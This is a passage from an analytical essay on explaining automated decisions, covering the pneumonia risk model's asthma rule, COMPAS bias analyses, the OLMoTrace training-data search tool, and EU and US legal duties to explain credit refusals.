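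The researchers could have probed the network for the asthma rule by changing the asthma entry in each patient's record, and done the same for every other input. One of the datasets had only 46 inputs, or 1,035 pairs, so checking the network was more feasible than their decision suggests. But probing shows only how the network behaves in the cases tested, whereas the readable model's weights show how it scores any patient.

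Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the records of 14,199 of these patients, about 11% of whom had died. They fitted an additive model with ten pairwise terms, which reached an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.846 for random forests (a standard opaque method) and 0.843 for logistic regression. The model's graph for asthma showed that having asthma lowered the predicted risk, so they needed no special tool to find the asthma rule.

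The graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also showed lower risk. Caruana and colleagues again suspect that these patients are treated earlier and more aggressively. The 1990s project had missed both patterns. According to the conference talk *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the old rule-learning program hadn't produced any rules about chest pain or heart disease, though the neural network had probably learned those patterns too. The researchers' worry about what else the network had learned therefore seems to have been justified.

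Another graph, for heart rate, had a strange shape. When Caruana and colleagues looked into it, they found that 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero and that nobody had one between 40 and 120. Apparently, whoever compiled the data had entered every normal value as zero.

An expert can correct the asthma term by deleting it or redrawing its graph. If asthma subtracts 0.5 from the log-odds (an invented figure), the estimate for a patient who would otherwise have the average risk of 11% falls to 7%. Deleting the term restores 11%, and changing it to +0.5 raises the estimate to 17%. But the expert can't use the records to check whether +0.5 is right, because they contain few asthmatics who went without intensive care. The new number is therefore a medical judgement, which the doctor who chose it can be asked to defend.

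Deleting asthma from the data and retraining the model would be less safe. Caruana and colleagues warn that removing an input and retraining changes the graphs of related inputs. Wheezing is also among the 46 inputs, so its graph could then wrongly show some of the lower risk that the model had linked to asthma.

The repair may also lower the model's test score. A test set from the same hospitals includes asthmatics who received the same intensive care, so a model that predicts their survival scores better. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) calls the unrepaired model a good one for health insurers but says it needs repair before doctors use it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to know what will happen to patients under the usual care, while a doctor wants to know what would happen without it. Reading the formula is therefore not enough to tell whether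 the asthma term is a mistake, because that depends on what the model is used for.

Reading every graph is impractical in larger models. Caruana and colleagues also fitted an additive model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using 3,956 inputs and the records of 195,901 people. For each patient, they looked at the six terms that raised the risk most. For one patient with a 93% predicted chance of returning, all six terms were drugs, several of them for chemotherapy. Together they added 1.54 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 4.7. A doctor could infer that the patient had a cancer that wasn't responding to treatment.

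A list like this would not have exposed the asthma rule, because a term that wrongly lowers the risk comes at the bottom. Someone would have to look there, or at patients with suspiciously low scores.

In the pneumonia project, the people who wanted the explanation had the unusual advantage of being able to reject the model, and they did so before it harmed anyone. The later study of the additive model used old records, so it shows how an expert can find and repair a fault, but not whether patients did better as a result.

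### COMPAS seen from outside

People who questioned COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending, could not examine its formula because its owner, Northpointe (now called equivant), keeps it secret. The tool gives scores from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 counts as low risk.

Journalists at the news organisation ProPublica tested the scores in 2016. They used a public records request to get the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida, which mainly uses COMPAS to decide whom to release before trial. They then matched the scores to criminal records by name and date of birth. In a random sample of 400 cases, they found errors in 3.75%. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives these results for reoffending within two years:

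| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Of those who did not reoffend, share scored medium or high | 45% | 23% |
| Of those who reoffended, share scored low | 28% | 48% |
| Of those scored medium or high, share who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

Checking this table doesn't require the formula. The table compares scores with later arrests and shows that the mistakes affected the two groups differently, but it doesn't show why.

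ProPublica also reported that black defendants were 45% more likely to get a medium or high score than white defendants of similar age, sex and criminal history who had reoffended equally often. This claim depends much more on how the score works. It came from a logistic regression in which the journalists accounted for age by sorting defendants into three bands: under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45.

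Northpointe disputed the analysis but declined to share its calculations, according to Privacy International's *ProPublica analysis finds bias in COMPAS criminal justice risk scoring system*. The company did disclose that the formula used factors such as education and employment.

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, tried to work out part of the formula from the same kind of data. The company's guide for practitioners described the score as a weighted sum of a person's age, their age at first arrest, and several subscales for matters such as past violence. Only the two ages can lower the score. The lowest score at each age should therefore belong to someone with a clean record who has just been arrested for the first time, and should show how much age contributes by itself. This method works even though the public data lack most of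 the questionnaire answers, as long as they include such a person at nearly every age.

The lowest scores formed a curve when plotted against age, and it was steepest for the young. If the guide was right, they should have formed a straight line. Rudin and colleagues estimate that the raw score for violent reoffending falls by 0.205 per year of age until about 22, by 0.070 per year until about 35, and more slowly after that.

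On that curve, an 18-year-old scores 0.92 higher than a 24-year-old with the same record, but ProPublica's regression puts both in its "under 25" band and treats them as the same age. If the black defendants in that band were younger on average than the white ones, the regression would attribute some of the effect of age to race.

Rudin and colleagues then subtracted the estimated effect of age and tried to predict the rest of the score from criminal history, with and without race. Including race reduced the error by only 2% to 3%. They concluded that COMPAS has "at most weak dependence on race" after accounting for age and criminal history. I think this leaves room for some dependence, because including race reduced the error in all eight comparisons they ran, and their data had none of the 22 questionnaire items on education, work and drug use, which they expected to be strongly related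 to race.

ProPublica's table is accurate even if its critics are right. Rudin and colleagues found that a model using only age would be just as unfair by ProPublica's measure, so age may explain much of the pattern. Whether a court should detain somebody for being young is a separate question, and people can only argue about it if they know that age drives the score.

The company's reply to Rudin and colleagues shows how little information outsiders had. The company objected that they had mistaken "a clearly informal description" for the real formula, which suggests that the real one does transform age. They answered in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* that the description was an equation. The company also pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, while they had counted charges. When they switched to arrests, a clearer relationship with criminal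 history began to appear. They had previously found that relationship surprisingly weak, so one undisclosed detail had affected one of their main results.

The number of inputs caused similar confusion. Critics often said that COMPAS used 137, but in 2018 equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* said that the great majority of these aren't used in the risk score. Rudin and colleagues accept that the violent score uses at most 26. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, then with 26 inputs about 23% of people would have a mistake in theirs, rather than the 73% calculated earlier, so critics who can't see the formula can easily get such an estimate wrong by a factor of three.

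Individual scores were even harder to explain. One man with 22 arrests and 40 charges, including armed robbery, got the lowest possible score for violence. A clerk may have mistyped his record, the public data may be wrong, or the formula may give little weight to past crimes. Rudin and colleagues couldn't tell which, and they acknowledge that only the designers of COMPAS could verify their reconstruction. Anyone with the formula and his questionnaire could have calculated his score.

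According to the company, every agency that uses COMPAS already has full access to the scoring process. Defendants don't have that access, and in the Wisconsin case that Rudin and colleagues describe, they received only a statement that the calculation was proprietary. So the agency can check a score but may have no reason to, and the defendant, who has the strongest reason to check it, can't. ProPublica was a weak forum by Bovens's definition because it could ask questions and damage the company's reputation but couldn't compel an answer. In March 2020, Rudin and colleagues wrote that the company was trying to make its model public under a patent, which they called "a big change".

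### OLMoTrace and word-for-word matches

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes both the parameters and the training data of its OLMo language models, so it can let users search the data directly, which ProPublica could never do. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool in Ai2's public chat service that highlights parts of an answer and shows where the same words appear in the training data. For the largest of the three models supported at release, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

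It works in five steps:

1. Find the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data, without running past the end of a sentence.
2. Keep the most distinctive ones, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. Fetch up to ten passages containing each stretch, chosen at random if there are more.
4. Merge stretches that overlap, and passages from the same document.
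5. Rank the documents by BM25, the word-search formula, according to how well they match the whole conversation.

For the first step, Ai2 prepared an index of the training data, because reading through all the data for every answer would take far too long. The index lists every position in the data in alphabetical order of the text that follows it. To look up a phrase, the software finds where the phrase would belong in the list, as a reader finds a word in a dictionary. It does this by repeatedly halving the list, which takes only about 42 steps for 4.6 trillion entries. If the whole phrase isn't there, the entries just before and after that place show how much of its beginning does appear. The software runs this search from every position in the answer at once. In a test on 98 conversations, with answers averaging 458 tokens, the search took 4.46 seconds on average.

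The software measures how distinctive a stretch is by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens in the training data. A lower product means a more distinctive stretch. Three tokens that each make up 1% of the data give 0.01³, or one in a million. Two that each make up 0.001% give one in ten billion, so the shorter stretch counts as more distinctive. Liu and colleagues first tried keeping the longest stretches, but that method found less relevant documents.

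The OLMoTrace paper suggests three uses for its tool. The first is checking facts. When a model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, the tool found web pages with the same words, and a user could follow the links to judge whether the sources were reliable. The second is finding out whether a phrase is original. In a story written in the style of Tolkien, "I'm going on an adventure" matched a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. The third is studying how a model does mathematics. OLMo solved a competition problem correctly, and one line of its calculation appeared word for word in the data from the last stage of its training.

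Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents as causes of the answer, or even as evidence for it. The search doesn't run the model or use its parameters, so it would return the same passages if a person had typed the answer. OLMo may have been trained on the hobbit story and still have produced that line because of thousands of other texts. The retraining experiments found the same gap between resemblance and influence. Documents can also match without being useful. In an early version of the tool, a human expert rated the top document's relevance at 1.90 on average, on a scale from 0 to 3.

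Matches can also be missing where a user most needs them. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) reports an OLMoTrace analysis of an OLMo model's moral judgements. Of the matching text, 86% was in the model's intermediate reasoning, 12% in its explanation and only about 1% in the decision itself. This may be partly because a decision takes few words. But a loan assistant's decision could also be a single word, and finding "refused" in a million documents would not explain why an applicant got that answer.

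A search that finds no match doesn't rule out copying, either. If a model copies code but renames the variables, each new name interrupts the matching text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested this by searching for the source of renamed code. OLMoTrace did better than a rival method on snippets of seven tokens, which seldom contained a renamed variable. On snippets of more than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 percentage points lower than the rival on a measure that gives full marks when the true source is ranked first and half marks when it is ranked second.

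Despite these limits, outsiders can check the tool's results. An author who finds a long passage from her book in them knows that the book, or something quoting it, was in the training data. She can open the document herself. Ai2 has also published the data and the core of the software, so she doesn't have to trust its search.

Any developer that has kept its training data could offer the same search, including the developer of a closed model. It might not want to, because such a tool makes copyrighted text and personal information in the data easier to find, as Liu and colleagues note. They compare their tool with a feature of a closed model, the "double-check" button in Google's Gemini app, which highlights parts of an answer and shows similar results from Google Search. This may help a user check a fact, but the web changes constantly and isn't the same as Gemini's training data. An author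 who finds her book this way knows that it is online but can't conclude that Google trained on it.

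## What laws and courts require of an explanation

Northpointe could refuse to share its calculations with journalists, and a developer can decide not to make its training data searchable. A legal duty to explain takes away that choice for the information the law covers.

### The Austrian credit score in court

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) refers to the customer who was refused the €10 phone contract as CK. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the credit agency to give her meaningful information about the logic of the automated decision. The agency challenged the order in court, claiming that a trade secret protected everything it hadn't already told her.

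The agency had told CK a score and said that it had given "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data about her. The score suggested very good credit, yet the assessment behind the refusal had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. In October 2019, an Austrian court found that the agency had broken the law. That decision became final, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that the agency had done enough, even though the agency had disclosed nothing more. CK took the city to court.

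The Vienna court asked an expert what the agency would have to disclose. The expert listed the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value CK got for each factor, and the ranges within which different data get the same value. The expert said the agency should also give CK a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. The Vienna court then asked the CJEU whether European law required this much disclosure.

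Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that a contract requires and decisions to which the person has explicitly consented. In those two cases, the person can still demand that a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and Article 12 requires that information to be concise and intelligible.

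These duties can also apply to a credit agency that only calculates a score and leaves the decision to the phone operator. The CJEU had already ruled on this in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. As the law firm Arthur Cox (2025) summarises the ruling, a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when making or ending a contract. Otherwise, the agency could have avoided explaining its calculation by saying that the operator made the decision, and the operator would have had to explain a calculation it had never seen.

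### What the agency has to explain

The word "explanation" appears in the GDPR's recitals, which help courts interpret the law but don't create rights by themselves. Some scholars, including Wachter, had therefore argued that the GDPR gave no right to an explanation of a particular decision. The CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) does give that right. The agency must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to CK's data to reach the result, so a plausible account of how credit scores usually work isn't enough. She must be able to understand which of her data the agency used, however complex the calculation was.

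Sending her a complex formula doesn't satisfy this duty, and neither does describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The problem seems to be complexity rather than mathematics, since most people could follow a simple formula such as "You missed three payments, each adds 0.13, and we refuse above 0.40."

The CJEU suggested that the Vienna court could accept an account of how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. The CJEU didn't require this kind of explanation, and one counterfactual may not be enough. If CK were told "With one fewer missed payment, you would have got the contract", she still wouldn't know whether her address or sex also counted.

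The Vienna court had also asked whether CK must get enough information to verify the explanation herself, since a company could otherwise give her a false one. The CJEU required less. She can check her own data under another part of Article 15, and she can ask for the credit profile the agency gave the operator. If that profile differs from the score she was shown, the agency must explain why. But she may not be able to tell whether its explanation is true without seeing the formula or other people's records.

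If the agency believes this information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court. That body weighs the interests in each case and decides how much CK may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, but the CJEU held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a blanket rule.

This arrangement serves accountability fairly well, because an authority can study the formula while the applicant gets an explanation she can understand. But she depends on the authority's willingness to examine the formula, and the City of Vienna had been satisfied with very little. The CJEU doesn't decide the underlying dispute, so the case went back to Vienna more than five years after an Austrian court had first found in her favour.

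### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR's right applies most clearly when no person had a real say in the decision. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that people make with a model's help. It lets the people affected demand an explanation from the "deployer", the person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. The "provider" develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, according to the definitions reproduced by Osborne Clarke (2026).

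The right covers decisions based on the output of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, such as those that assess creditworthiness, except systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then get "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. For a loan decision, the explanation should include the lender's threshold.

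In CK's case, it isn't obvious who the deployer would be. The phone operator made the decision, but the agency ran the software and supplied only a score. Article 86 also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. An unofficial guide, agentliability-eu's *EU AI Act Article 86*, describes it as cumulative with the GDPR, but the article's wording seems meant more to fill gaps. CK would probably rely on the GDPR, while someone refused by a loan officer who had considered a score along with other evidence would be more likely to need Article 86.

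### Whether Article 86 already applies

In July 2026, the EU postponed many of the AI Act's duties through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. For systems listed in Annex III, Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III apply from 2 December 2027. The Omnibus doesn't amend Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, so that article keeps the Act's general starting date. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) gives that date as 2 August 2026.

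Lawyers' summaries give different impressions of how much of the EU AI Act has been postponed. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) states that obligations for providers and deployers of high-risk systems now apply from December 2027, which seems to include a deployer's duty to explain. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) warns against assuming a blanket extension and advises checking the date of each obligation. Neither discusses Article 86 by name, and Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* (2026) does not include it in its list of rules that took effect in August.

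SRD's approach fits the published text better, but a refused applicant may still be unable to use Article 86. Article 6, which contains the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, is in the postponed part of the Act. A lender could argue that its system isn't legally high-risk until Article 6 applies. The applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which already includes credit scoring.

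Article 111 is a bigger obstacle. As amended, it applies "this Regulation" to operators of high-risk systems already in use before December 2027 only if the design changes significantly from that date on. Taken literally, "this Regulation" includes Article 86. On that reading, nobody could rely on Article 86 yet, and a lender that never changed its system's design might never have to explain its decisions under it. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.) SRD Rechtsanwälte describe the exemption as covering "the high-risk obligations". On that narrower reading, Article 86 could already apply to existing systems. A court will have to choose between these readings.

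Even if Article 86 applies now, the duties that support it have been postponed. Providers don't yet have to give deployers the information needed to interpret a system's output, and deployers don't yet have to tell people that a high-risk system is being used on them. A lender may therefore owe an applicant an explanation but lack the information to give one, and the applicant may not know to ask.

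The remedies are also unsettled. *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion published by Austria's social affairs ministry, considers claims for damages under the GDPR and Austrian equal treatment law, as well as claims against the provider.

### Reasons for refusal in United States credit law

In the United States, a lender must explain why it refused an application, whether a person or a model made the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, the lender generally has 30 days to notify the applicant of its decision. The notice must give the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. It isn't enough to say that she failed the lender's internal standards or didn't reach a qualifying score.

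The official commentary on Regulation B suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered, but the lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against her. "Number of missed payments" could therefore be enough, without the 0.13 per payment or the 0.40 threshold. This is less than the CJEU requires, but the applicant gets it within weeks and without going to court. If the lender relied on a credit report to refuse her, she can also get a free copy and dispute any errors.

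For scoring systems, the commentary allows lenders to choose reasons by comparing the applicant with others. They can list the factors on which her points fall furthest below the average for all applicants, or below the average for those who only just passed. Here is an invented example:

| Factor | Refused applicant | Average of all applicants | Average of those who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
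| Income | 20 | 25 | 22 |
| Time at current address | 10 | 22 | 14 |
| Payment history | 15 | 24 | 26 |

Her largest shortfall is in time at her current address (12 points) when she is compared with all applicants, but in payment history (11 points) when she is compared with those who just passed. Both comparisons are accurate and the commentary allows both, although she might respond quite differently to the two reasons. So even with a fully readable scoring system, the lender has some choice about which reason to call the main one.

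The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that issues Regulation B, stated in Circular 2022-03 that lenders can't use a model so complex that they can't give specific and accurate reasons for denying credit. The circular also noted that post-hoc explanations are approximations and that lenders must be able to validate their accuracy, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. Circular 2023-03 added that lenders can't pick the closest reason on the Bureau's sample form if it doesn't reflect the actual reason.

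These circulars are guidance, which the Bureau can revoke much more easily than a regulation. In May 2025, under new leadership, it withdrew 67 guidance documents at once. In late 2026, a lender would be unwise to treat the circulars as settled law or to conclude that complex models are exempt. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the statute and Regulation B, and withdrawing a circular doesn't change either.

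### Which approach could meet these duties

None of these laws requires an interpretable model, but one makes all these duties easier to meet, because the lender can read the reasons directly from it. The lender still has to put those reasons into plain language and explain anything the model leaves out, such as the threshold.

External probing can produce the kind of account the CJEU suggested, if the lender has kept the version of the model that made the decision. SHAP and LIME are riskier. In the earlier example, the applicant was refused because of her high income, but a notice based on SHAP would have named only her missed payments. Readings of activations are even further from what these laws require, because they rarely show what caused a refusal.

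None of these rules clearly gives a refused person the right to see the training data that most influenced the decision. The GDPR entitles her to data about herself, so she may be able to see and correct her own record if it is in the training data. But the most influential records will usually belong to other people. The CJEU defined the "logic involved" as the procedure and principles applied to her own data, and a list of strangers' records would be neither concise nor easy for her to understand. She could still argue that those records are part of the logic because they shaped the weights that produced her score. The reasons required in the United States concern the applicant and her application, not the people whose records trained the model.

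Training-data attribution is more useful to authorities. The GDPR lets a data protection authority obtain any information it needs for its work. The AI Act gives market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce it, access to the training data of high-risk systems. An authority could therefore order a retraining experiment without showing anyone's credit history to the applicant. Under the Omnibus, bodies that protect fundamental rights can also obtain documents through the market surveillance authority, which must request them from the provider or deployer where necessary.

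### Explanations from an interested party

Under all of these laws, the explanation comes from a company that may lose if the applicant challenges it successfully. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that this makes post-hoc explanations unsuitable for meeting such legal requirements. A lender explaining a refusal may prefer an explanation that is hard to dispute, whereas a developer debugging her own model wants an accurate one.

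The conflict of interest matters more because different methods, settings and comparison groups give different explanations of the same decision, and often nothing establishes which is right. The lender chooses the method, settings and comparison group, and the applicant can't repeat the analysis because she doesn't have the model. An interested party can also make such explanations misleading. Bordt and colleagues conclude that there are often better ways to achieve the aims behind legal duties to explain.

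The argument is convincing for lists of feature scores, where the lender chooses the method and nobody else can run it, but less so for a counterfactual that a court can test on the stored model. The lender can still choose which counterfactual to offer, so the applicant or the court should be able to propose others.

Interpretable models don't remove the conflict of interest either, because a lender could present a clear formula that isn't the one it used. In CK's case, the agency gave her a simple explanation based on equal weighting and a score that didn't fit the refusal. An independent party must be able to check that the disclosed formula, applied to her record, gives the score actually used.

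### Accountability without explanation

Some scholars would rely less on explanations and more on proof that a system followed the rules or works well. *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), by Kroll, Huey and colleagues, argues that publishing a program's code is neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability. Even readers who understand the code can't tell from it whether the organisation used that program. The article proposes ways to prove that an organisation fixed its rules in advance and applied them to everyone.

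A lender could start with a cryptographic commitment. It runs its formula and threshold through a program that turns them into a short code, and publishes the code before deciding any applications. Nobody can work out the formula from the code, and if the lender later switches formulas, the new one won't match the code. When it refuses an applicant, it can add a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that her score of 0.44 came from the committed formula and her record, without revealing the formula.

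This would address much of the dispute in Vienna. The agency could have kept its trade secret, and a score that didn't come from the procedure it had committed to would have failed the check. But the proof only shows that the lender applied its rule correctly. It still succeeds if the record wrongly lists a third missed payment, or if the rule is unfair to everyone. Kroll and colleagues also propose designing software so that its owner can prove further properties, such as that it meets a chosen standard of non-discrimination. But somebody has to think of those properties first, and they can miss important ones, as the pneumonia researchers of the 1990s missed the pattern for chest pain.

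London (2019) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* that where knowledge of causes is incomplete, careful testing of a model's accuracy matters more than being able to explain it. He points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and that nobody is sure why lithium stabilises mood. Evidence that these drugs helped patients justified using them. He also warns that when a model is readable, people can be tempted to mistake its associations for causes.

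This is a strong argument about whether a hospital should use a model, but a weaker one about whether a lender treated an applicant properly. A model that is right 95% of the time may still be wrong about her, and its average accuracy gives her nothing specific to dispute. Lenders also can't measure accuracy the way researchers do in a drug trial, because they can't see whether the people they refused would have repaid. And an applicant and a lender may not want the same result, as a patient and her doctor usually do.

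Liability could give companies a reason to prevent errors even if nobody can explain them. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, covers software. A court can presume that a product was defective if technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. A patient injured by a faulty diagnostic model might therefore win compensation without anyone explaining the model's output.

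The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not refused credit. CK could seek compensation under the GDPR instead, but she would have to prove that the agency had broken the law and that this had harmed her. She would probably need to know how the agency had used her data to prove a breach, unless the breach was the agency's failure to explain this to her.
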